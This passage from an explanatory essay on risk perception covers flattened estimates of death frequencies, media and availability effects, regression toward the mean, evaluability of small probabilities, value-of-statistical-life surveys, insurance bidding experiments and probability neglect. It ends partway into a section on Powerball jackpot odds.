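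The students' wrong answers were consistent with each other. On average, they thought accidents killed 26.3 times as many people as strokes, and strokes 10.5 times as many as emphysema, a lung disease. Multiplying these ratios gives 276 for accidents compared with emphysema, close to the average of 269 the students gave when they compared the two directly. The true ratio was about 5. People seem to have a fairly stable but partly wrong sense of how common these causes are.

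### Words and occupations

A slope below 1 could mean that people don't like writing large numbers. To check this, Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with topics unrelated to death. One group of 111 students judged how many times more often one word appears in print than another, for pairs such as "the" and "cork". Another 118 people compared the numbers of Americans in different occupations, such as nurses and lay midwives.

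| Pairs compared | Largest true ratio | Log-log slope | Correlation with true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death (students) | 120,000 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Occupations | 1,229 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Words | 6,126 | 1.03 | 0.90 |

The judged ratios for words rose almost exactly in proportion to the true ratios and were about twice as large, so these students showed little reluctance to give large numbers. People underestimated ratios between causes of death once the true ratio passed about 50, well within the range of the word pairs. Discomfort with large numbers therefore can't fully explain the low slope.

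*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up experiment that supports the same conclusion. People gave the odds that they had picked the more frequent of two causes of death. They readily gave very large odds, most of which were unjustified. More than half of the answers were above 50 to 1. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and those who gave a million to one or more were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1.

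The control has some weaknesses. Everyone in a group saw the same pair first, and the first answer may set the scale for later ones. The average answer to the first pair was about 4 for deaths, 116 for words and 265 for occupations, so the word and occupation groups may have started with larger numbers in mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues also mention a 1971 study in which John Carroll asked people to estimate the frequency of single words instead of comparing pairs. The slope was 0.58, about the same as for deaths, so people may judge word frequencies in proportion only when asked for ratios.

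### Estimating the deaths themselves

A ratio can't show which of two causes a person has misjudged, so in a third experiment Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 students for the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly right. The students saw the remaining 40 causes in alphabetical order and could change their answers.

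The researchers dropped three students whose estimates added up to more than 50 million deaths, about a quarter of the population, and one whose answers were all implausibly low. That left 39 students in the car-death group and 31 in the electrocution group. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates for nine causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Car-death group | Electrocution group |
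|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism. In the car-death group's estimates it killed 25,900 / 379, or about 68, times as many. The slope calculated from these two causes is

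b = log(68) / log(369,000) = 1.83 / 5.57 ≈ 0.33

The electrocution group's estimates give a ratio of about 244 and a slope of about 0.43.

A slope calculated from only two causes can mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to all the causes except smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, although the car-death group's average guess was 88 deaths a year. That group's estimate for botulism was about twice the value on their curve, and their estimate for heart disease was about half. On the curve, the ratio between the two causes is about 270 and the slope is about 0.44. So a general flattening reduced the ratio from its true value of 369,000 to about 270, and errors specific to botulism and heart disease reduced it further to 68.

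The curve is also flatter for rare causes than for common ones. By a rough calculation from its equation, the slope is about 0.2 near 10 deaths and about 0.7 near 100,000. The car-death group hardly distinguished between causes with one death and causes with twenty. Apart from smallpox vaccination, every cause in that range got an estimate between 171 and 379.

People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, but the point where overestimation gave way to underestimation depended on which death toll the researchers had given them. It was about 800 deaths a year for the group told the toll from car accidents and, less clearly, about 250 for the group told the toll from electrocution. In the United States, which then had 205 million people, those are yearly risks of about 1 in 256,000 and 1 in 820,000. A risk of 1 in 500,000 lies between them, so the car-death group would overestimate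 it and the electrocution group would underestimate it. The car-death group also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because they had started from a larger number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

The students' average estimates still followed the true order quite well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 on logarithmic scales. But the causes ranged from 1 death to more than a million, so anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will do well on that measure.

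### Tornadoes, lightning and the news

The flattening can't explain why people gave very different estimates for causes that killed about equally often. Tornadoes and lightning each killed around 100 people a year, but the car-death group estimated more than five times as many deaths from tornadoes as from lightning. They also estimated four times as many deaths from homicide as from diabetes, though diabetes killed twice as many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the flattening the "primary bias" and errors like these the "secondary bias".

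The secondary errors were much the same from group to group. The distances of the estimates from the fitted curve had a correlation of 0.91 between the car-death and electrocution groups. Both groups' estimates were above the curve for accidents, pregnancy, floods, tornadoes and cancer, and below it for smallpox vaccination, diabetes, lightning, heart disease, tuberculosis and asthma.

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the reason was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had named the availability heuristic. Violent and spectacular deaths are easier to remember, and newspapers report more of them. On 184 days in 1975, the local newspaper reported 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed more people than homicide.

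A later study compared two newspapers on opposite coasts. The number of deaths a paper reported correlated closely with the number people estimated, even after allowing for the true frequencies (0.89 and 0.85). Slovic and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously, since editors may also print what readers already consider important.

Telling people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that vivid memories and publicity could mislead them, and they did no better than 22 who got no warning. In another test, students saw earlier answers to 19 pairs, learned that all of them were badly wrong, and tried to improve them. Those who also read an explanation of the likely causes got closer to the truth 54% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't, and both rates are about what they would have achieved by moving the old answers up or down at random.

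The idea that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes because of the news became a standard textbook example. But as Pachur (2024) points out in *The perception of dramatic risks*, the 1978 paper did not statistically test whether dramatic causes as a class were overestimated. He searched more than 800 articles for repetitions of the study and found two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, that had collected both frequency judgments and measures of media coverage. He then tested all three data sets in the same way.

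Pachur sorted 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, leaving out suicide and pregnancy. He based the sorting on remarks by Lichtenstein and colleagues and remarks in a companion paper. Some of these remarks were about which causes people had overestimated, which made the sorting more likely to show an effect in the 1978 data. To guard against this, he also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was.

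He compared each cause's true rank with its rank in people's estimates and in media coverage. He summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't.

Dramatic causes were far too prominent in the media in all three countries. Being dramatic moved a cause up about ten places out of 41 in media coverage, but only about one place in people's estimates. The 1978 data favoured an effect on estimates, with a Bayes factor of about 8, or about 6 with the independent ratings. The German and Swiss data each favoured no effect by a factor of more than 4, and the three data sets together favoured no effect by a factor of about 7.

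The results were a little less clear when Pachur added eight data sets that had only frequency judgments. Across all eleven sets, the drama ratings had a small positive effect, and the Bayes factors were inconclusive. A strong tendency to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes is therefore unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

The best predictor of people's estimates in Pachur's analysis was how many people in their own circle had died from each cause. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in the 1978 data. People may discount what they see on the news because they know it isn't typical. Friends and relatives are a small sample but a fairly unbiased one, since a death in the family is memorable whatever the cause.

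Pachur's analysis uses ranks, so it is not evidence for or against the general flattening. Someone who estimated every toll at its square root would say that heart disease killed 859 people and botulism between one and two. Their slope would be 0.5, but their ranks would all be correct. Pachur acknowledges that using ranks hides any distortion that leaves the order unchanged. He chose them partly because some causes had no deaths in some countries, and zero has no logarithm.

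### How uncertainty flattens a curve

The flattening might come from people being unsure rather than believing that rare dangers are more common than they are.

Suppose half of the causes each kill 100 people a year and the other half each kill 10,000. A woman knows this, but not which causes are in which half. For each cause, she has a vague impression from memory of the number of deaths, and it is always wrong by a factor of ten, half the time too low and half the time too high.

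If her impression is 10 deaths, she knows the cause kills 100, and if it is 100,000, she knows the cause kills 10,000. An impression of 1,000 could come from a cause that kills 100 or one that kills 10,000, so her safest guess is 1,000, which is halfway between the two tolls on a logarithmic scale.

| Actual deaths | Her impression | Her estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 or 1,000 | 100 or 1,000 | 316 |
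| 10,000 | 1,000 or 100,000 | 1,000 or 10,000 | 3,162 |

On average, she overestimates deaths from the rare causes about threefold and underestimates deaths from the common ones about threefold. The common causes actually kill 100 times as many people as the rare ones, but her estimates give a ratio of 10, so her slope on logarithmic scales is 0.5. Yet she has no false belief about rare causes, and she couldn't have done better with the impressions she had.

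Noise alone would not have flattened her answers. If she had reported her impressions as they came, her averages would have been exactly 100 and 10,000, and her slope would have been 1. She would also have been wrong by a factor of ten every time, and by adjusting toward a typical value she is wrong only half the time. The flattening is the price of making smaller mistakes. (Some theorists use a similar Bayesian argument to explain decision weights, the influence that stated probabilities have on people's choices.)

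Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, argue that much of the flattening in estimates of deaths comes from this kind of regression toward the mean. They asked 45 students in Berlin to estimate yearly deaths in Germany from the same 41 causes, and told them that about 850,000 people died there each year. The estimates showed the usual flattening. The median was 15 for measles, which killed 2 people a year, and 50,000 for heart disease, which killed about 411,000.

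Hertwig and colleagues then sorted the data by the students' estimates instead of by the actual number of deaths. This reversed the bias, so that low estimates were on average too low and high estimates too high. If the students had simply overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, their low estimates should have been too high.

In the example of the two kinds of causes, the woman's estimates would be right on average if someone sorted them by her answers. The German students' estimates weren't, which suggests that they adjusted for only some of their uncertainty.

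The researchers also used the spread of the individual estimates to predict how often people would pick the wrong cause when comparing two. The predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual share of wrong choices across the 106 pairs, and people did better than predicted in 77% of the pairs. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference, which fits a lack of knowledge better than a lack of effort, although the payments were small.

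Uncertainty could also explain why the slopes differed between deaths, occupations and words. People read thousands of words a day and have a good idea of how common they are, so they have less need to fall back on a typical value. They meet fewer examples of occupations, and fewer still of deaths. This account fits Carroll's slope of 0.58 for single words less well, because people's estimates in his study had a correlation of 0.92 with the true frequencies.

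Lichtenstein and colleagues had proposed two other explanations for the flattening. One was that people start from a representative number and adjust it too little, which is close to the typical-value explanation but treats the result as a mistake. The other was that people remember about as many examples of rare causes as of common ones. The German data are evidence against this explanation, because people who listed deaths in their own circle listed many more from the common causes.

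Hertwig and colleagues don't claim that regression explains everything. If it did, the two ways of sorting their data should have given mirror-image curves, and they didn't quite. The difference might come from a reluctance to use very high numbers, which the word pairs were supposed to rule out as an explanation, or from people deliberately playing safe, as the woman in the example does.

Another, simpler reason people overestimate the very rarest causes is that nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths. An estimate for a cause that kills two people can be too low by at most two but too high by thousands. Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, attribute the slight overestimation in their survey to this limit. They found no sign that people underestimated common causes, though respondents' answers also shifted with the figures they received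 at the start. The limit at zero surely played some part in Oregon too, where the average guess for a disease that killed two people was 379, but it can't explain why students there estimated only 25,900 deaths from heart disease.

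## Judging and insuring against accident risks of one in a million

The students in Oregon had to guess how many people each cause of death killed, but people who live near a chemical plant may not have to guess their risk, because engineers can estimate the chance of a serious accident and officials can publish it. However, a figure such as 1 in 1,000,000 a year only helps people who would react differently to 1 in 100,000.

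### Accidents at a chemical plant

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) ran a set of experiments to test whether laypeople could tell which chemical plants were safer. They gave people the likelihood of a serious accident at a plant, along with comparisons to other risks such as dying in a car accident. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. Comparison scenarios with a known place on the probability scale seemed to help by calling up people's own feelings about risk.

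Suppose one person reads that a nearby plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, and another reads that a different plant has a 1 in 10 million chance. The second risk is a hundred times smaller, yet both probably seem "very unlikely, but possible". If the two readers rate their plants as about equally safe, neither has made an arithmetic mistake, because each saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with.

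A single comparison may not be enough to tell the two plants apart. The 1978 study's figures of 55,000 car deaths a year among 205 million Americans give a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,700 per person. One plant's risk is 27 times smaller and the other's is 2,700 times smaller, so both readers could conclude that their plant is far safer than driving and still rate the two alike. They would need comparisons with familiar risks closer to each plant's figure.

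### Evaluability

Kunreuther and his co-authors explain their results with evaluability, a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues. A number is easy to evaluate if people know its usual range and where good and bad values lie within it. Most people know that 38°C is a hot day, but someone without medical training can't tell whether a blood test result of 140 is good or bad. Nearly everyone has the same difficulty with tiny accident risks, because they don't know what a normal risk for a chemical plant is.

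When people see only one option (separate evaluation), a number that is hard to evaluate has little influence on their judgment. When they see several options together (joint evaluation), they can compare the numbers. For example, anyone who sees both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million can tell which is safer.

People in separate evaluation can even prefer less of a good thing. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which one group valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save between 85% and 98% of those 150 lives, and the groups that saw percentages above 90% valued it more highly than the group that saw the full 150. The experimenters thought that a phrase like "98% success rate" gives people a good feeling. Evaluability helps explain that feeling, since everyone knows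 that 98% is close to the maximum, but few people know whether 150 is a large number of lives for safety equipment to save.

Joint evaluation does not settle how people ought to react. Someone who sees both plants learns that one is a hundred times riskier, but still doesn't know whether either risk is worth moving house for. Survey respondents may also give more widely spaced answers because the researcher has drawn their attention to the difference. Most residents live near only one plant, so they normally judge its risk on its own.

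Replacing the number with words doesn't solve the problem either. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, a draft report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), describes an experiment on pairs of people. One person saw a probability as a slice of a pie chart and described it to the other without using numbers, for example as "very unlikely". The other person then estimated the probability. These estimates were fairly accurate for chances between 15% and 85%, but too high for small chances and too low for large ones. English may have no everyday words that distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million.

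### Why payment should rise in step with the risk

Economists have a stricter test than ratings of safety, because their theory predicts how much more a person should pay for a larger cut in risk. Let p be a person's chance of dying this year and r a small cut in that chance. U is how much the person values having wealth w while alive, and V is how much the person values leaving it to others after death. The most the person would pay for the cut, C, is the amount that leaves him or her no better or worse off:

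(1 − p) × U(w) + p × V(w) = (1 − p + r) × U(w − C) + (p − r) × V(w − C)

If r and C are small, the cut in risk adds about r × [U(w) − V(w)] to the right-hand side, and the payment takes away about C × m, where m is the average value of one more dollar. The two must cancel, so

C ≈ r × [U(w) − V(w)] / m

The fraction does not depend on r, so doubling the cut in risk doubles the payment. The log-log slope b from the earlier sections should therefore be very close to 1.

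Economists define the value per statistical life, or VSL, as the amount a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of dying, divided by the size of that cut. If someone would pay $10 to cut the risk by 1 in 1,000,000, the VSL is $10 million, and the same person should pay about $100 for a cut of 1 in 100,000. A million people who each paid $10 would together spend $10 million and could expect to prevent one death. Governments use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

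If people pay hardly any more for a larger cut in accident risk, that is much harder to defend as a sensible preference than it would be in the bird survey. Economists could reasonably disagree about how much more people should pay to save 200,000 birds than 2,000, because extra birds may be worth less and household budgets are limited. Those reasons carry little weight for accident risk, because a tiny increase in the chance of survival doesn't lose its value when a person has just bought another, and $100 is a small part of most yearly incomes.

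### Surveys on small cuts in risk

In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the existing surveys that had asked people what they would pay to reduce health risks, to see how well the answers fit this theory. They found that most of the surveys were poorly designed to show whether people would pay more for larger reductions. They also repeated a recently published survey whose results had looked plausible, and found that insensitivity to the size of the reduction could be a serious problem even there.

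Hammitt and Graham then ran their own telephone surveys, varying the design of the questions. An internal test compares the amounts that one person offers for different cuts in risk, while an external test compares the offers of separate groups who each hear about one cut. These correspond to joint and separate evaluation. Overall, the offers differed less than economic theory suggests they should.

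This kind of error affects policy directly. Suppose people would pay $50 for a new rule whether it cut their risk by 1 in 100,000 or by 1 in 1,000,000. A researcher who asked about the first cut would report a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million, and one who asked about the second would report $50 million. The value of a life in a cost-benefit analysis would then depend mostly on which risk reduction the researcher put in the questionnaire.

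Later surveys did not show much more sensitivity to the size of a risk reduction. In *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) distinguish weak sensitivity, in which people will pay significantly more for a larger cut in risk, from strong sensitivity, in which the amount they will pay is close to proportional to the cut. They cite an analysis of 405 VSL studies in which fewer than 20% showed even weak sensitivity. Given what Hammitt and Graham found about survey design, some of the other studies may have been designed in ways that kept them from detecting it.

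Herrera-Araujo and colleagues see two possible reasons. People's willingness to trade money for risk may change with the amount of risk in a way the simple theory misses, or people may not understand such small numbers. Researchers have tried to make the numbers clearer with visual aids such as arrays of dots, but Herrera-Araujo and colleagues doubt that these solve the main problem, because a tiny cut in risk is an abstract benefit that people will interpret differently.

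People may also disbelieve the figure. A respondent who hears that a filter would cut her risk by 1 in 10,000 might suspect exaggeration, and one who hears 1 in 10 million might doubt that anyone could measure it so finely. If both replace the figure with one they find more typical, their payments will differ proportionally less than the stated risks do. The same adjustment can flatten estimates of deaths. People's answers would then be reasonable given what they believe, but would still mislead a researcher who divides the payment by the risk in the questionnaire.

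### Asking about risks in percentages

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking people about much larger cuts in risk, of a few percentage points, such as a cut in the lifetime chance of developing cancer. They cite evidence that people understand a cancer risk of around 1 in 100 better than one of around 1 in 1,000, and remember it better three weeks later. A larger risk is also more likely to exceed the level at which people start to pay attention.

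The drawback is that payment is no longer proportional to the cut in risk when the cut is this large, for two reasons. First, at a VSL of $10 million, a cut of one percentage point would be worth $100,000, which most households couldn't pay, so they offer less. Second, people who are likely to die have less reason to save their money, so they offer more, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette. A player should pay more to go from five bullets to four in a six-chamber revolver than from two to one, although each payment removes one bullet.

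Their method estimates how payments change with the size of the risk reduction, the person's starting risk and their income, then uses the results to estimate what the person would pay for a tiny reduction. The model has three states, healthy, ill and dead, and a treatment can make the illness rarer, milder or less often fatal. When a treatment does all three, payment shouldn't be proportional to any one of them. If a lower chance of dying accounts for 60% of what a patient would pay, then doubling that benefit, provided it stays small, should raise the payment by only about 60%. A researcher who expected the payment to double would wrongly conclude that the patient had ignored the numbers.

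So far, Herrera-Araujo and colleagues have tested the method on simulated answers, and it recovered the values they had built into the simulation. The arithmetic therefore works if people answer questions about large risks consistently, but surveys of real people are needed to find out whether they do.

### Bidding for insurance

The payments in these surveys are hypothetical, so people lose nothing by naming a careless amount. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports two experiments that used real money and let people repeat their choices many times. The 1987 draft report describes both experiments in detail.

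In the first experiment, eight students from economics classes at the University of Colorado sat at computer terminals. The experimenters showed them 100 red and white poker chips, put the chips in a bag and drew one. After a white chip, every student received $1, and after a red chip, every student without insurance lost $4. Before each draw the students could bid for one of four insurance policies, which went to the four highest bidders at the price of the fifth-highest bid. This rule, known as a Vickrey auction, encourages honest bids because a student's bid decides whether he or she gets a policy but not its price. Someone who thinks insurance is worth 10 cents gains nothing by bidding 5 cents or 15.

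With one red chip among 100, the expected loss (the chance of the loss multiplied by its size) is 1/100 × $4, or 4 cents. Forty students made bids when there were 1, 10, 20 or 40 red chips, and another 24 students made bids when there were 60 or 90. The average bid was close to the expected loss when there were 20 or more red chips, but about two and a half times the expected loss when there was only one.

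But that average combined two very different reactions. More than a quarter of the bids at 1 in 100 were zero. The other bids averaged more than three times the expected loss, and the largest in the experiment was 50 times the expected loss. Charts of the bids at higher probabilities had one peak, near the expected loss, while the chart for 1 in 100 had two.

The share of students who bid anything rose from 60% in the first round with a 1 in 100 risk to 80% in the tenth, while the size of the positive bids stayed fairly steady until a jump in the last round. So the students who changed their behaviour mostly switched from ignoring the risk to paying for protection. McClelland and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a red chip becomes more likely after a run of white ones. No red chip came up in those ten rounds because the experimenters, who could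 tell the colours apart by touch, drew the chips in a fixed order to give students in every session the same experience.

A 1 in 100 chance of losing $4 is an expected loss of only 4 cents, so a zero bid might just mean that the bidder didn't consider it worth any thought. The second experiment therefore raised the loss to $40, for an expected loss of 40 cents, and 48 new students bid for 50 rounds. The most common bid was $1, followed by zero, and McClelland and colleagues found that this split lasted through all 50 rounds.

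In sessions of more than 100 rounds, students who always bought insurance paid about $100 to avoid, on average, a single $40 loss. Some lost all their money, though they had believed they were playing it safe. Students who always bid zero typically lost $40 once and ended up well ahead. But ignoring the risk was better only because the loss was small and the students faced it many times. A family that ignores a 1 in 100 yearly chance of losing its uninsured house can't rely on later years to make up for the loss.

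Risk aversion, in the economist's sense, doesn't explain the bids either. People who dislike risk will pay somewhat more than the expected loss for insurance, but for sums this small the extra should be tiny.

### Starting from the loss and adjusting down

McClelland and colleagues explain the two peaks as the result of two steps. People first decide whether a risk deserves any attention, since nobody can weigh every small danger in life. Those who dismiss the risk bid zero. The rest start from the full loss of $4 and adjust downward because it probably won't happen, but they stop too soon. If L is the loss and p its probability, their bid is

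bid = p × L + 0.023 × (L − p × L)

so on average they cover 97.7% of the distance from the full loss to the expected loss. The 2.3% that they leave out makes little difference to a likely loss but a great deal to an unlikely one. The bids below are calculated from this formula for a $4 loss.

| Chance of loss | Expected loss | Bid by the formula | Bid divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | $1.60 | $1.66 | 1.03 |
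| 20 in 100 | $0.80 | $0.87 | 1.09 |
| 10 in 100 | $0.40 | $0.48 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.04 | $0.13 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.000004 | $0.09 | 23,000 |

Between the last two rows, the risk falls by a factor of 10,000 but the bid falls only from 13 cents to 9 cents, a slope of about 0.04. If people start from the loss, those who take a one-in-a-million risk seriously will pay nearly as much as they would for a much larger one.

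The last row goes far beyond the evidence, however. McClelland and colleagues fitted the formula to six averages, for chances between 1 in 100 and 90 in 100. Their matching formula for the share of people who bid at all gives a negative share for risks rarer than about 1 in 500, so it must be wrong somewhere below 1 in 100. A chance of 1 in 100 was low for a laboratory, but it is ten thousand times greater than the risks that worry people who live near chemical plants.

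Colin Camerer and Kunreuther found no such overpayment in similar experiments at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, where average prices stayed near the expected loss even at low probabilities. McClelland and colleagues attributed this to the Wharton students' training in decision science and finance, which had taught them about expected value. This may be right, but the Colorado students were taking economics classes, so the difference in training might have been small. The two teams also used different kinds of auction. People can evidently learn to price small risks sensibly, but it is less clear how much training they need.

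### Worry and a thousandfold rise

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums of money and much smaller probabilities. Some participants knew the exact chance of a loss, while others had only ambiguous information. Again, many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the information was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more.

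Schade and colleagues found that when people had ambiguous information, raising the chance of a loss by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what they would pay for insurance. Payments depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

The ambiguity weakens the first result somewhat. People who don't trust a probability have some reason not to respond when it changes, and people with no firm figure may not notice a thousandfold difference. Worry could also be a sign of a cautious temperament, or something else that makes people buy insurance of every kind. Still, the odds of most real disasters are ambiguous, so the experiment may be closer to a homeowner's situation than drawing from a bag with exactly 99 white chips would be.

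### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a name to this lack of response. He argued that when people feel strong emotions about an outcome, they concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Large differences in probability often matter to people, he wrote, but far less than standard theory predicts once emotions are involved.

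Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, cite an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee. People said the most they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that might give them a short, painful electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the penalty was losing $20 instead, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. The log-log slopes of payment against probability, calculated from these figures, are about 0.08 for the shock and 0.63 for the money.

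Zeckhauser and Sunstein then studied risks of the size that regulators deal with. They asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and half of the versions described the cancer in gruesome detail. The last column of the table is the mean payment divided by the risk.

| Cancer risk | Description | Students | Mean | Median | Payment per cancer case prevented |
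|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Plain | 20 | $241 | $100 | $24 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Plain | 19 | $59 | $25 | $59 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Gruesome | 13 | $250 | $100 | $25 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gruesome | 15 | $211 | $200 | $211 million |

When the risk was described plainly, students were willing to pay about four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times larger, a log-log slope of about 0.6. When the description was gruesome, the mean amounts for the two risks hardly differed, and the median was higher for the smaller risk.

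A more painful cancer is a good reason to pay more, but it should raise the payments for both risks in the same proportion, because in the derivation above the badness of the outcome is inside the fraction and the cut in risk is outside it. At Harvard, the gruesome description instead raised the mean payment for the smaller risk from $59 to $211 and left the mean for the larger one almost unchanged.

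With 13 to 20 students in each group, a few people could have produced much of this pattern. An earlier run at the University of Chicago showed a similar pattern, with medians of $100 and $25 for the two risks under the plain description and $100 for both under the gruesome one, but Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that sample was also too small for firm conclusions. The students chose their answers from a list that stopped at "$800 or more", which may also have pushed the averages closer together. Every version removed the arsenic risk completely, just as the nets in the bird survey saved every bird in danger, so someone who mainly wants to stop thinking about cancer gets the same relief from eliminating either risk.

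If people are buying peace of mind, "neglect" may be the wrong word for some of what they do. Sunstein notes that people who accept that flying is very safe may still refuse to fly because they don't want to spend the flight in fear. That fear is unpleasant however unlikely a crash is, so avoiding it is worth something. But people who drive because they are afraid to fly take on a greater risk. A government that spends money on reassurance when the public wanted safety may also save fewer lives than it could have.

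Anger can have much the same effect as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a study that compared radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people indignant because somebody else caused it, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. People reacted the same way to nuclear-waste risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but their reactions to radon depended on the size of the risk. Outrage affected reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk, which helped people judge chemical plants, reduced this effect only modestly.

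A vivid word in the question can raise what people will pay for insurance. According to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that people would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered a crash from any cause, including terrorism. The purchases were hypothetical, but the paper also pointed to signs of similar mistakes in real insurance markets.

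Sunstein expected market pressure to make people pay more attention to probability. The Colorado auctions are some evidence against this, since the students had real money at stake and still split into the same two groups after 50 rounds.

### Two groups behind one average

Because of this split, average payments can mislead researchers. Suppose that 100 people face a risk of 1 in 100,000, and that 80 of them would pay $100 to remove it while 20 would pay nothing. The average is $80. If the risk were 1 in 1,000,000, only 40 would pay $100, and the average would be $40. A researcher who looked only at the averages would find a slope of 0.3 on logarithmic scales and might conclude that each person pays somewhat less for a smaller risk. But everyone in this example would pay either $100 or nothing at both levels of risk, and the smaller risk only reduces the number who would pay.

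Such averages can be misleading. If all 100 people valued protection at $40, an insurer who charged $50 would sell no policies, but in the example 40 people would buy one. McClelland and colleagues raise the same objection to decision weights. A weight that seems to show that people exaggerate a 1% chance may average together people who exaggerate it a lot and people who treat it as zero.

The split also appears outside the laboratory. McClelland and colleagues surveyed residents near a landfill in Monterey Park, California, that had become a federal hazardous-waste site, and asked them to place its health risk on a ladder of familiar dangers. One large group put the risk at about the level of the sweetener saccharin, and another put it near that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Scientific monitoring had found no significant risk, but McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody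 can be certain the worried group was wrong, whereas the chances in the bag of chips were known. House prices fell further in neighbourhoods where more people were in the worried group.

The average of the residents' answers describes neither group. The first group needs to hear about any danger it is ignoring, while the second needs a reason to stop worrying. McClelland and colleagues feared that more information about a trivial risk could alarm the people who had been ignoring it without calming anyone else.

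*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, the reverse of what financial advisers recommend. One explanation in that paper is that people don't protect themselves against anything whose probability is below some threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show that a rational person might also go uninsured against rare disasters. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and if it takes enough, it can make sense not to look into insurance at all, even when the price is good.

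If people ignore risks below a threshold, describing a risk over a longer period should raise it above the threshold for more people. A 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake each year adds up to about a 1 in 5 chance over the 25-year life of a factory, and managers are far more likely to take the second figure seriously, according to the 2002 review by Kunreuther, Meyer and others. Someone who simply multiplied probabilities by losses would treat the two figures alike, because they describe the same danger. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest using the longer period to encourage people to buy flood insurance. In six experiments with real incentives, they found that the effect stayed the same size when people made their decisions from experience. This eases the worry that a homeowner who has lived through ten dry years since reading the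 figure will trust those years more.

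## Buying lottery tickets at odds of 1 in 292 million

The insurance experiments involved small chances of a loss, whereas lottery players pay real money for a far smaller chance of an enormous gain. On October 7, 2015, the organisers of Powerball, one of the two largest games that American states run jointly, cut the chance of winning the jackpot from 1 in 175,223,510 to 1 in 292,201,338. The change made the odds 67% longer and allowed jackpots to grow much larger.

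### Longer odds and bigger jackpots

A Powerball player picks five ordinary numbers and a Powerball, and wins the jackpot by matching all six. Under the old rules, players chose from 59 ordinary numbers and 35 Powerballs. There are 5,006,386 ways to pick five numbers from 59, so there were 5,006,386 × 35 = 175,223,510 possible combinations. The new rules had 69 ordinary numbers and 26 Powerballs, which gives 11,238,513 × 26 = 292,201,338 combinations.

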